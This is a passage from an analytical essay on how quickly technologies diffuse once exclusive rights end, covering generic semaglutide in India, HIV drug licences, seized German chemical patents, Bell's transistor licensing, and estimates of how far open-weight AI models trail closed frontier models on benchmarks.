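India is now a test of that last case. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy, treats type 2 diabetes and obesity by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite and regulates blood sugar. Novo's main Indian patent on the drug expired on March 20, 2026. An analyst quoted in *Why is India's obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP-1 rush?* (Sharma, 2026) said Indian patients get no public reimbursement for obesity drugs and very little from private insurance.

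Indian companies had prepared to sell copies of semaglutide before exclusivity ended. Advisers to CDSCO, the national drug regulator, had reviewed a clinical trial from Sun Pharma and recommended approval of its version. Bloomberg's *Sun Pharma to Launch Generic Ozempic on 'Day 1' of Expiry* (2026) reports that Sun told analysts weeks ahead that it would launch on "day 1" with enough stock. The day after expiry, at least six companies began selling copies, according to ThePrint's *Dr Reddy's, Sun Pharma, Glenmark kick off generic semaglutide price war*. *India's GLP-1 Market Nears Rs 2,000 Crore as Semaglutide Boom Slows* (Roy, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Pharmarack showing that 17 companies had launched 35 brands by May. A trade association put the number of companies at 31.

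Prices fell at once. The first copies cost 1,300 to 4,200 rupees a month, while starting doses of Novo's two brands cost 8,800 and 10,850. Novo had already cut its prices by up to 37% in November 2025, according to Business Today (2026). After the copies arrived, it cut the price of the starting dose of its diabetes version by another 36% and that of Wegovy by 48%. American brand prices moved in the opposite direction. The difference may be because Indian patients who pay for their own medicine are less willing to stay with an expensive brand.

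*No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) describes a 33-year-old mechanic and fuel pump attendant in Mangaluru who earns 35,000 rupees a month. His doctor prescribed a generic that costs 3,360 rupees for four injections, about a tenth of his monthly income. At Wegovy's earlier starting price, the drug would have cost him nearly a third.

Monthly semaglutide sales rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September (Business Standard, *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry*, 2026). Revenue rose proportionally less, from 480 million rupees to 1.13 billion, so average revenue per unit fell by about 38%. In September, generics made up about 74% of all units and 84% of injections.

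These figures also suggest that the generics mostly added sales. If the original brands had 26% of the units in September, they sold about 113,000, nearly the same as total sales in February. Novo's brands in India kept their volume at lower prices, and the generics seem to have reached people who had not been buying semaglutide, whereas in the American cases generics mainly replaced the brand.

Most of the growth came early. Unit sales rose 38% in March and 88% in April, then 12% in May, 4% in June and 18% in July. They were flat in August and rose 7% in September. Pharmarack describes the market as "plateauing".

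The April jump probably overstates how many patients started treatment. Distributors and wholesalers were stocking dozens of new brands, and the trade association told Sharma that this boosted early sales. *Demand-supply mismatch in Semaglutide mkt to correct in 2-6 months* (Rajput, 2026) reported that supply still exceeded demand in June and that stock was building up. Only seven of the 35 brands sold more in May than in April. But sales in September were almost 50% higher than in April, which would be hard to explain if most of the early stock had stayed on the shelf.

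Not every company could supply a reliable copy. In July, Dr. Reddy's delayed supplies of generic semaglutide after it found a problem with the active ingredient in some batches (Fierce Pharma, *Dr. Reddy's presses pause on generic semaglutide supply after flagging API issue*). It also had to recall product in Canada. Its managers said in October that Canada still had too little generic competition, even though Indian companies had more stock than they could easily sell at home (Business Standard, *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets*, 2026). Each country approves medicines separately, so a surplus in one does not quickly end a shortage of suppliers in another.

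Semaglutide's main competitor in India is tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and which is still under patent. Tirzepatide came under pressure when the generics arrived, but it had returned to its earlier growth by May, when its unit sales rose from 93,000 to 104,000. Pharmarack attributes the recovery to specialists who trust the evidence behind the original products. The Free Press Journal reports that in the year to August, tirzepatide had nearly 62% of the GLP-1 market by value and semaglutide about 34%. Semaglutide sold more units, but tirzepatide costs much more. The annual figures include more than six months before the generics arrived.

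The findings of Castanheira and colleagues suggest that a patented substitute should gain, and tirzepatide did keep growing. But semaglutide's use also rose sharply, unlike that of most of the American medicines they studied. The likely reason is price, which fell by more than half within days for many buyers who were paying for the drug themselves. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, since these drugs were new to India and demand was already rising before March. Without a similar country where the patent lasted, nobody can tell exactly how much of the fourfold increase the patent's expiry caused.

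### HIV medicines and compulsory licences

Generic competition lowered prices most in HIV treatment, and it began in India, which granted no product patents on medicines until 2005. Indian companies could therefore lawfully copy drugs that were under patent elsewhere. In 2000, a year of treatment with three HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 at the original makers' prices. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. By the end of the decade, the cheapest combinations cost less than $100 a year.

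The number of people on HIV treatment in low- and middle-income countries rose from about 400,000 at the end of 2003 to about 4 million at the end of 2008. The Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR paid for much of this treatment, but they could hardly have done so at the prices charged before cheap copies arrived. At $10,000 per person, drugs for 4 million people would have cost $40 billion a year, compared with $400 million at $100 per person.

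Countries that did recognize the patents could use a compulsory licence to buy the Indian copies. Thailand issued one in November 2006 for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz and, two months later, one for Abbott's combination of lopinavir and ritonavir. The price of efavirenz roughly halved. *Government Use Licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai et al., 2011) estimated that over five years the licences would give about 18,000 more patients access to efavirenz and 3,400 more access to Abbott's combination.

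A licence that cuts a medicine's price by 70% may barely change its use if patients were not paying for it. Brazil licensed efavirenz in May 2007. Merck had charged $1.59 a pill and offered a 30% discount, but Indian companies sold it for about $0.45. Brazil already gave HIV drugs to patients free of charge, and about 75,000 of the 180,000 people in its programme took efavirenz, so the licence saved the government about $30 million a year but had less room to increase the number of patients than Thailand's did.

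Brazil also shows how much the entry lag depends on whether a copy already exists. Indian pills, which were already being made, arrived within months of the licence, while a Brazilian state laboratory that set out to make its own delivered none until early 2009, nearly two years after the licence.

### Can patents make medicines spread sooner?

Abbott responded to the Thai licence by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of its HIV combination that did not need refrigeration. A company that doubts it will keep exclusivity in a country may decide not to sell there.

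In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman compared the launch dates of 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002 with each country's patent law and price controls. Drugs reached the market sooner in countries with longer and broader patent protection, and later in countries that regulated prices.

The likely reason is that a company must pay to launch a drug by registering it, setting up distribution and persuading doctors to prescribe it, and has less reason to do so if copies will soon take its sales. The same problem reduces marketing after a patent expires, but here it arises before the first sale.

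Countries with strong patents are often richer and have better health systems, which could also attract early launches. Cockburn and colleagues allowed for differences in income and health policy, and their results generally held when they compared each country with itself as its laws changed. But they measured when a drug first went on sale, and a drug can be on sale for years at a price few people in the country can pay.

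## How much did opening patents help those who lacked the know-how?

Indian drug companies already knew how to make HIV medicines and semaglutide, so they could supply copies soon after the law allowed it. After the First World War, the US government gave American chemical firms the right to use thousands of German patents, but many of the firms could not make what the patents described. When the Bell telephone company licensed the transistor in 1952, it also taught licensees how to make one. These cases help show how much of the delay in copying comes from patents and how much from missing know-how.

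### The seizure of German chemical patents

Between 1900 and 1910, German firms received 70% of US patents for synthetic organic compounds, which include most modern dyes. American organic chemistry still relied largely on natural products made from wood. In 1914, Germany supplied 90% of the indigo Americans used. A British naval blockade stopped the last shipments of German dyes in March 1915, and by 1917 the price of indigo had risen from 20 cents a pound to nearly 70 cents.

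The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 at first let American firms use enemy-owned patents only if this helped the war effort. An amendment in March 1918 allowed the Alien Property Custodian, a government official, to sell enemy property. One week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them on the government's behalf, non-exclusively and at below-market rates.

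Moser and Voena count more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents. The foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 firms, granting most of the licences between 1919 and 1922. Moser and Voena's 2009 draft gave a narrower range of 1920 and 1921. No record of the exact dates is available, so any estimate of how long the licences took to have an effect is uncertain by a few years.

### More invention, but years later

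Moser and Voena compared the patents that American inventors received in licensed and unlicensed fields from 1875 to 1939. Their data cover 7,248 subclasses, the narrow categories that the patent office uses to sort inventions. New tariffs and better scientific training affected all of organic chemistry, so they should have raised patenting in both kinds of field.

After 1918, American inventors received about 0.15 more patents per year in a licensed subclass than the comparison predicts. That is a 24% increase over the average of 0.62, which Moser and Voena round down to "about 20 percent" in their conclusions. The estimate falls to 16% without the subclasses created after 1919. The patent office also files many inventions under several subclasses, so one invention can appear in the data many times. When each patent counts only in its main subclass, the estimate falls to 8% and is no longer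 statistically significant.

Another test suggests a larger effect. American firms mostly took licences in fields where they were weak. Before the war, Americans had 85% of the patents in the subclasses where confiscated patents were available, but only 50% in the subclasses where firms licensed one. To correct for this, Moser and Voena predicted the number of licences in each subclass from the number of confiscated patents, which the firms did not control. By this estimate, each licence added about 0.3 patents a year, compared with about 0.1 in the simpler estimates. An increase of a fifth is a reasonable middle figure, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

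The increase also took years to appear. In licensed subclasses, it first became clear among patents granted in 1927, and the largest gains began with patents granted in about 1931. Patents typically took three years to be granted, so inventors applied for the 1931 patents in about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences (eight to nine years in the 2009 draft). Later in the 1930s, a licensed subclass produced 0.25 to 0.6 extra patents a year, at least 40% of the average. The overall increase of about 20% therefore combines a very small effect in the early 1920s with a large one in the 1930s.

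This timing makes it less likely that the war caused the increase by removing German competitors. German inventors received 259 US patents in these fields in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. If American inventors had gained only because the Germans were absent, the gains should have come during that absence.

A German patent granted in 1912 would have expired in 1929 anyway, just as the effect of licensing was becoming large. The main benefit of licensing such a patent must have been that American firms could start learning ten years sooner.

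These figures measure invention, not production or use. A firm can make a German dye for years without inventing anything patentable, or patent a dye that nobody ever makes. Firms usually learn to copy a product before they improve on it, so American production of German chemicals probably started well before the peak in patents. Six to nine years is therefore too long an estimate of the entry lag, but the histories of individual firms show that even copying was slow.

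### What the patents left out

In late 1919, American companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. Besides having the patents, the company had arranged in 1916 to learn the methods of Levinstein, a British firm that had bought a confiscated German dye plant. Du Pont still needed several years of experiments to make indigo successfully. Some of the delay was due to money. In the recession of 1920, its dye research team shrank from 565 people to 217.

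A 1923 court case tested whether a skilled reader could follow a German patent. Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cinchophen from the patent and failed. This was only one chemist and one drug, but Freedman was better educated than many of the people who would have tried to use these patents in a factory.

The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the patents and the American production equipment of the German firm Bayer, including those for 63 drugs, but it could not work out how to make the drugs. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left at the plant knew how to run the machines.

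American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the Haber-Bosch process. BASF's patents described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail, but left out specifics about the catalysts, which make the reaction fast enough to be useful, and about how to prepare them. American firms had to work out the catalyst chemistry and also learn to design and run the plant.

These cases involve two kinds of missing knowledge. BASF could have written down its catalyst recipe but kept it secret, while Bayer's supervisors had knowledge that was at least partly tacit. The difference affects how quickly a technology spreads, because an owner can reveal a recipe in an afternoon, but others can acquire a skill only by practicing it or hiring someone who already has it.

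Moser and Voena looked for signs of learning by doing in Du Pont's patents. Each licence that Du Pont held in a subclass was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year, and each licence held by another firm with 0.014 more. We would expect this if firms learned mainly by making the products themselves. But Du Pont chose its own licences and may have picked fields in which it already planned to do research, so the difference is weak evidence that making the products led to the extra patents.

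### How German firms responded

*Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 30% increase in invention by the German chemical firms whose inventions were licensed. Drug companies often argue instead that compulsory licences discourage invention, because a company that expects to lose its patents has less reason to pay for research.

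An earlier draft, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), sorts 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 into 212 research fields. In 101 of them, American firms had licensed at least one patent. Fifty German firms had patents licensed, above all Bayer and BASF. More inventors began to patent in these 101 fields, and the increase was greatest where there had been little competition before, probably because firms that had faced few competitors now had to invent more to stay ahead.

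Some of the extra patents may not have been worth much. German owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent, and in the draft, the increase was smaller among patents kept for at least five years. The figures for individual firms are also less certain after the mid-1920s, when Bayer, BASF and four other large companies combined to form IG Farben. Baten and colleagues had to divide IG Farben's patents among the six companies according to what each had patented before the war.

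The German firms lost their American patents but kept their German ones, and had little reason to expect another confiscation soon. Firms that expected a government to license their patents regularly might respond differently. Moser and Voena similarly suggest that compulsory licensing may do little harm to incentives if it is a one-time response to an emergency.

### Bell teaches its competitors to make transistors

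The transistor switches and amplifies electric current. Electronic devices previously used vacuum tubes for this, which were bulky and often burned out. Three physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor in 1947, and the main patents were granted in 1950 and 1951.

AT&T had a political reason to share the transistor. The government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high licence fees. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies would do with the transistor.

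In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium at which Bell explained how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. Afterwards, more than 30 companies bought a licence for $25,000, an advance on royalties of 5% of each transistor's selling price. Bell lowered the rate to 2% in 1953. It also published its course material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

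Some licensees soon had products. Sony, then a small and struggling Japanese company, got its licence in 1954 and by 1957 had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended Bell's course while working for Centralab, another licensee.

Nagler and colleagues measured the effect on later inventions by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents. They matched 72 transistor patents with 2,287 patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952. The two groups received citations at similar rates until the symposium. From 1953, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% compared with the average for the matched patents.

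The table breaks down this increase by who made the citing invention. The first two columns of numbers use the study's own scaled measure of citations per patent.

| Citing company | Average for matched patents | Extra citations to transistor patents | Relative increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 1.48 | 2.02 | 136% | 100% |
| Attended a symposium | 0.11 | 0.66 | 612% | 33% |
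| Did not attend | 1.37 | 1.36 | 99% | 67% |
| Neither attended nor held an early licence | 1.08 | 1.21 | 112% | 60% |

Companies that attended a symposium increased their citations about six times as much, in relative terms, as those that did not. This suggests that the teaching helped, but the companies that sent engineers were also the most interested in transistors and would probably have invented more than others anyway.

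Two-thirds of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended, which is harder to reconcile with the importance of teaching. These companies also did not get the know-how mainly by hiring inventors from Bell. Nagler and colleagues separated out patents by people who had ever patented for Bell, their co-inventors, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors, and found that this group contributed nothing to the increase. They suggest that the patents and Bell's books contained enough information for many inventors. If so, much of what engineers needed to know about transistors could be written down, and Bell had chosen to publish it, whereas BASF had kept its catalysts secret.

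But a citation doesn't show that a company could make a transistor. An inventor could buy transistors from a licensee, use them to design a better hearing aid, and cite Bell in the patent. Making transistors may have required much more tacit knowledge than using them. The study therefore shows that many inventors did not need the symposium to build on the transistor, but not how many companies could have made transistors without it.

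In 1956, AT&T settled the government's lawsuit by accepting a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that required it to license its existing patents for free. Surprisingly, citations to the transistor patents did not rise any further when the royalty fell to zero. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access to the patents mattered more than what it cost. This is plausible for the royalties that Bell charged, but 2% was already low, so its removal is little evidence of what a 20% royalty would have done. The patents in the study were also at least four years old by then, and inventors in such a fast-moving field would have begun to cite newer ones.

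### Why did the transistor spread faster than German chemistry?

Patents that built on the transistor increased almost immediately after the symposium, while the German licences took six to nine years to have their largest effect. Bell's teaching may not explain the whole difference, because the two cases also differed in other ways.

The United States already had a strong electronics industry in 1952. RCA and General Electric were major competitors of Bell Labs, and engineers elsewhere had years of experience with radios and vacuum tubes. In 1919, by contrast, few American chemists knew how to make synthetic dyes. Even without a symposium, American electronics companies would probably have learned to use the transistor faster than American chemical firms learned to make German dyes.

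The studies also measured different things. Moser and Voena counted all American patents in a field, whereas Nagler and colleagues counted citations to particular patents. A company can add a transistor to an existing product and cite Bell's patent within a year or two. It takes longer to build enough expertise to raise the number of inventions across a whole branch of chemistry. So the comparison is consistent with the view that teaching speeds up diffusion, but it is not enough to estimate by how many years.

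The 1956 decree is a closer comparison because it covered thousands of Bell's other patents, for which Bell held no symposium. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back invention by others. Nagler and colleagues repeated the analysis without the transistor patents and found that citations rose by about 17%, compared with about 135% for the transistor in 1952.

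Nearly all of the increase after the decree came from inventions in the same field as the original patent, but the transistor patents also gained many citations from other fields. Nagler and colleagues attribute the difference to the transistor being a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves over time and is useful in most parts of the economy. Patents on such a technology can hold back inventors in many industries. This probably explains much of the difference, but Bell also promoted the transistor and taught people how to use it, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of those efforts from the effect of the invention's importance.

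The decree's 17% is close to the roughly 20% that Moser and Voena found for chemicals. Nagler and colleagues describe the increases in that study and in Fiona Murray and Scott Stern's work on biotechnology as between 10% and 20%. An increase of this size may be a reasonable first guess for the effect of opening an ordinary patent without helping others use it. For the reasons above, it would be a poor guess for something as widely useful as the transistor.

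### When does opening a right speed up diffusion?

In Bell's own industry, a lack of customers held competitors back more than the transistor patents did. AT&T still controlled nearly all American telephone service in the 1950s, and its operating companies bought more than 90% of their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary. Another company could license the transistor but would have struggled to sell a telephone exchange that used it. Nagler and colleagues compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries and found a large increase outside telecommunications but none within it.

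This comparison also answers an objection to the main result, that the transistor was too unusual for any set of matched patents to really show what would have happened to it without the licences. It uses different industries' citations to the same patent, so the importance of the invention is the same on both sides.

Opening patents also matters less to companies that already have permission to use them. IBM, RCA and General Electric had agreements with Bell to use each other's patents before 1952, and their citations to the transistor patents rose much less than those of other companies.

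Studies of individual patents may disagree so much partly because some patents keep out more competitors than others. Galasso and Schankerman found that citations to a patent rose by 50% after a court invalidated it, but they studied litigated patents. A company rarely pays for a lawsuit unless it has a use for the invention and the patent is in its way, so the average patent probably blocks fewer people. The gene patents for which Sampat and Williams found no effect may have blocked very few, perhaps because researchers could obtain licences or work on a gene without the owner objecting.

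If an exclusive right does keep others out, the speed of diffusion after it ends depends on who receives the technology and what comes with it. An experienced company may need only permission. A less experienced one can catch up faster if the owner publishes its methods or trains its staff, as Bell did. A company that receives only the patent, as with the German chemicals, may have to spend years experimenting. People who download an AI model need less know-how, because they receive a working product along with the right to use it.

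The effect of ending a patent early also depends on whether competitors can learn to make the product while the patent is in force. Suppose a patent has ten years left and a competitor needs eight years of practice. If the competitor can practise while the patent is in force, it will be ready before expiry and can enter in year ten. Ending the patent today would let it enter in year eight, only two years sooner. But if the patent also prevents it from practising, it can start only after expiry and will enter in year eighteen. Ending the patent today would then let it enter ten years sooner, although for the first eight years the change would seem to have had no effect.

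The German chemical licences were closer to the second case, since American firms could not normally run a patented process until they had permission. Makers of generic medicines and developers who want to match a closed AI model are closer to the first, since both can start work early.

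## How far behind the frontier are open-weight AI models?

AI developers match each other's models much faster than American firms learned to make German dyes. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on one broad index. But estimates made in 2026 range from about two to ten months, mostly because people measure the lag differently.

### How to turn a test score into a lag

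The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high and count the days between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi's weights became public on November 4, 2026, and it scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. The first closed model at that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier.

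Epoch AI uses a slightly different rule. It takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and counts the lag from the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January, another scores 110 in April, and an open-weight model scores 100 in June. Raschka's rule gives a lag of five months, because a closed model first reached 100 in January. Epoch's rule gives two months, because the closed frontier stayed at 100 until April.

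"Not significantly better" is also a lenient test. Epoch recalculates its index many times on resampled test results and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can pass. If the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one, Epoch's average lag for early 2026 would rise from four months to six.

### What does a gap of eight points mean?

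The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts AI models and benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. It can compare models that took different tests, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three from test scores alone, then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) sits at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150, which means that only differences between models are meaningful.

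The average gap in early 2026, eight points, can mean a large difference in scores on one test and a modest one on another. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. By the formula, a model at 142 should score 33% on ARC-AGI and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, the same models should score 43% and 59%.

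The gap can also be expressed as a difference in task length. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of this horizon. At that rate, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

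Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, it takes nearly seven months to rise eight points. Dividing Epoch's average gap of eight points by its average lag of four months gives a faster rate of 2 points a month, so that ratio is not a reliable way to convert points into months.

The average gap in points is inconsistent with the average gap of four months because the first is a plain difference between scores, while the second counts statistical ties as catching up. The stricter six-month figure implies 1.3 points a month, close to the measured trend. Dividing a gap in points by about 1.2 is therefore the best way to convert it to months, and the result should be compared with the six-month figure, not the four-month one.

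### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023. The estimate was rough, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in points averaged 7, with an interval of 0 to 14. The May 2026 study, which covered only January to May of that year, found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

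Epoch describes the second gap as slightly larger than the first, but this is hardly evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The first study's interval easily includes four months, and the two studies averaged in different ways. The first gave equal weight to each level of the index, and the second to each day.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on a forum in 2026, found longer lags. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open-weight model doing so, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

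Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's task lengths. It estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction of METR's method, but the result roughly agrees with Epoch's index. At Epoch's rate of five ECI points per doubling, a ratio of 1.74 corresponds to about four points, and the index showed a gap of about five at the time.

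Lags on narrower skills can be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

Raschka's figures, the most recent, use the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index relies on item response theory, a family of statistical methods that the ECI also uses. On December 3, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put it 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

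Ergo doesn't change how far open-weight models as a group are behind the frontier, because Kimi was already available and better. Ergo's own lag matters to American agencies and companies that refuse to use Chinese models.

### Why does the lag grow between releases?

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although its score had not changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The new release shortens the lag, which then starts growing again, so a graph of it has a sawtooth shape.

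Suppose a new open-weight model catches up with a more recent closed model every R months, and each is L months behind when it comes out. The lag rises steadily from L to L + R, so its average is

mean lag = L + R/2

If Moonshot or a competitor replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro after 60 days, the average lag over that period would be 64 + 30 = 94 days. Measuring the lag only at release would underestimate this average by a month.

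The table shows how large this effect has been, using Epoch's scores and release dates as of September 2026. It follows the strict rule, which requires the first closed model at a level to score at least as high as the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model at its level | Days behind at release | Days until the next catch-up | Days behind by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
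| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | o1 | 34 | 186 | 220 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 25, 2025 | o3 | 100 | 186 | 286 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 | 70 | 243 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 | | |

The lag at release averaged 112 days over the four completed cycles, but the average lag over all 542 days was 172 days. The formula predicts 180 days, which is close given how uneven the intervals were.

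Six other open-weight models set records during this period without reducing the lag. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored higher than any earlier open-weight model but lower than o3. Between July 2025 and January 2026, developers broke the open-weight record three times while the lag grew from 100 days to 286. The R in the formula is therefore the time between open-weight models that reach the level of a newer closed model, which can be much longer than the time between releases.

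### What makes the lag look too short or too long?

The most important bias probably comes from public benchmarks. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight developers do more of this, and gives it as one reason why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short. Consistent with this, the forum analysis found lags nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

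But the private and public benchmarks may have measured different skills. All three reasoning benchmarks, where the gap was largest, were private. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and closed models had some exposure to ARC-AGI's questions. Both would raise the closed models' scores and make the gap look larger than it is.

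Private tests can also exaggerate the gap when the open-weight model is set up badly. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another hosting company that promises not to store data. If that company makes a mistake in the setup, the model scores lower than it should, and a small loss of quality is hard to detect.

Luck adds to the bias. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability by chance, and testers usually try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early. Epoch also warned in October 2025 that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough test scores to be included in the index.

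Old tests have the opposite effect. When most good models score close to 100%, an open-weight model may appear to have caught up when it has not. Testers therefore replace old tests with new ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version of its main index, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the hard subset of CritPt v2. But changing the tests makes scores from different years hard to compare, so Raschka used the Progress Index instead.

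Even a well-built index can give very different lags for nearly the same score. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 150.85, above GPT-5's 150. If it had scored one point less, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to reach its level, and GLM-5.1's lag at release would have been 243 days instead of 140. Epoch's 90% interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 149.3 to 152.0, so either lag could be right.

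Epoch also recalculates past scores as new results arrive. In the data it published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. In the September data, the gap was 10.7 points.

None of these lags account for models that closed developers keep for their own staff. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and estimates that Anthropic's Mythos may have finished training about 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had also held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out 178 days after Anthropic first had a model at that level. The lag would be shorter if Moonshot also waited before releasing Kimi.

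The public lag is therefore shorter than the time from when a capability first existed to when it became available to everyone.

### Can three months and ten months both be right?

There are at least three published estimates of how far Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, was behind the frontier. TIME reported that it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that model's release. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release. Epoch's October 2025 study rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, for a lag of zero.

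These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 16 months are how long people waited for an open-weight model as capable as GPT-4, while the 71 days are how long before Llama a closed model had first reached Llama's level. The two can differ greatly when a new open-weight model passes several closed models at once. Epoch's zero also depends on counting a statistical tie as catching up.

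DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. At release, it was 34 days behind the frontier by Epoch's scores and the strict rule, and 130 days behind by Raschka's index. In the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 did not match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. An updated R1 matched it eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

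The "days behind at release" in the table above measure the lag by looking back from an open-weight release. The lag can also be measured forward from a closed release, as the time until any open-weight model does as well. This distinction is probably the most important one for people who have to prepare for a new capability.

In Epoch's September data, open-weight models had matched ten of the closed models that led the index from September 2024 onward. The wait ranged from 116 to 286 days and averaged 203, or nearly seven months. The true average may be higher, because this leaves out the three most recent leaders, which no open-weight model had yet matched. Matching a leading closed model therefore usually took longer than the four months someone might expect on hearing that the newest open-weight model was "four months behind".

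Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This gap is longer than its estimates for open-weight models, partly because some of the best early open-weight models, such as Llama, were American.

Averages can also hide large differences between skills. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in a web page building contest in which developers voted without knowing which model built each page. On a test of computer terminal tasks, it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for a leading closed model. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means that graders should prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

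Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues use, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, and attribute this partly to the software built around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the frontier in general capability by about six months on average in 2026. This is Epoch's figure under the strict rule, and it lies between the forum analysis's results for public and private tests. Three months is a fair estimate for the leading open-weight model soon after a good release. The lag may be closer to eight to ten months for skills that developers have not trained their models to show on public tests, though poor hosting of open-weight models and lucky scores by closed ones could account for some of it.

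### Has the lag been shrinking?

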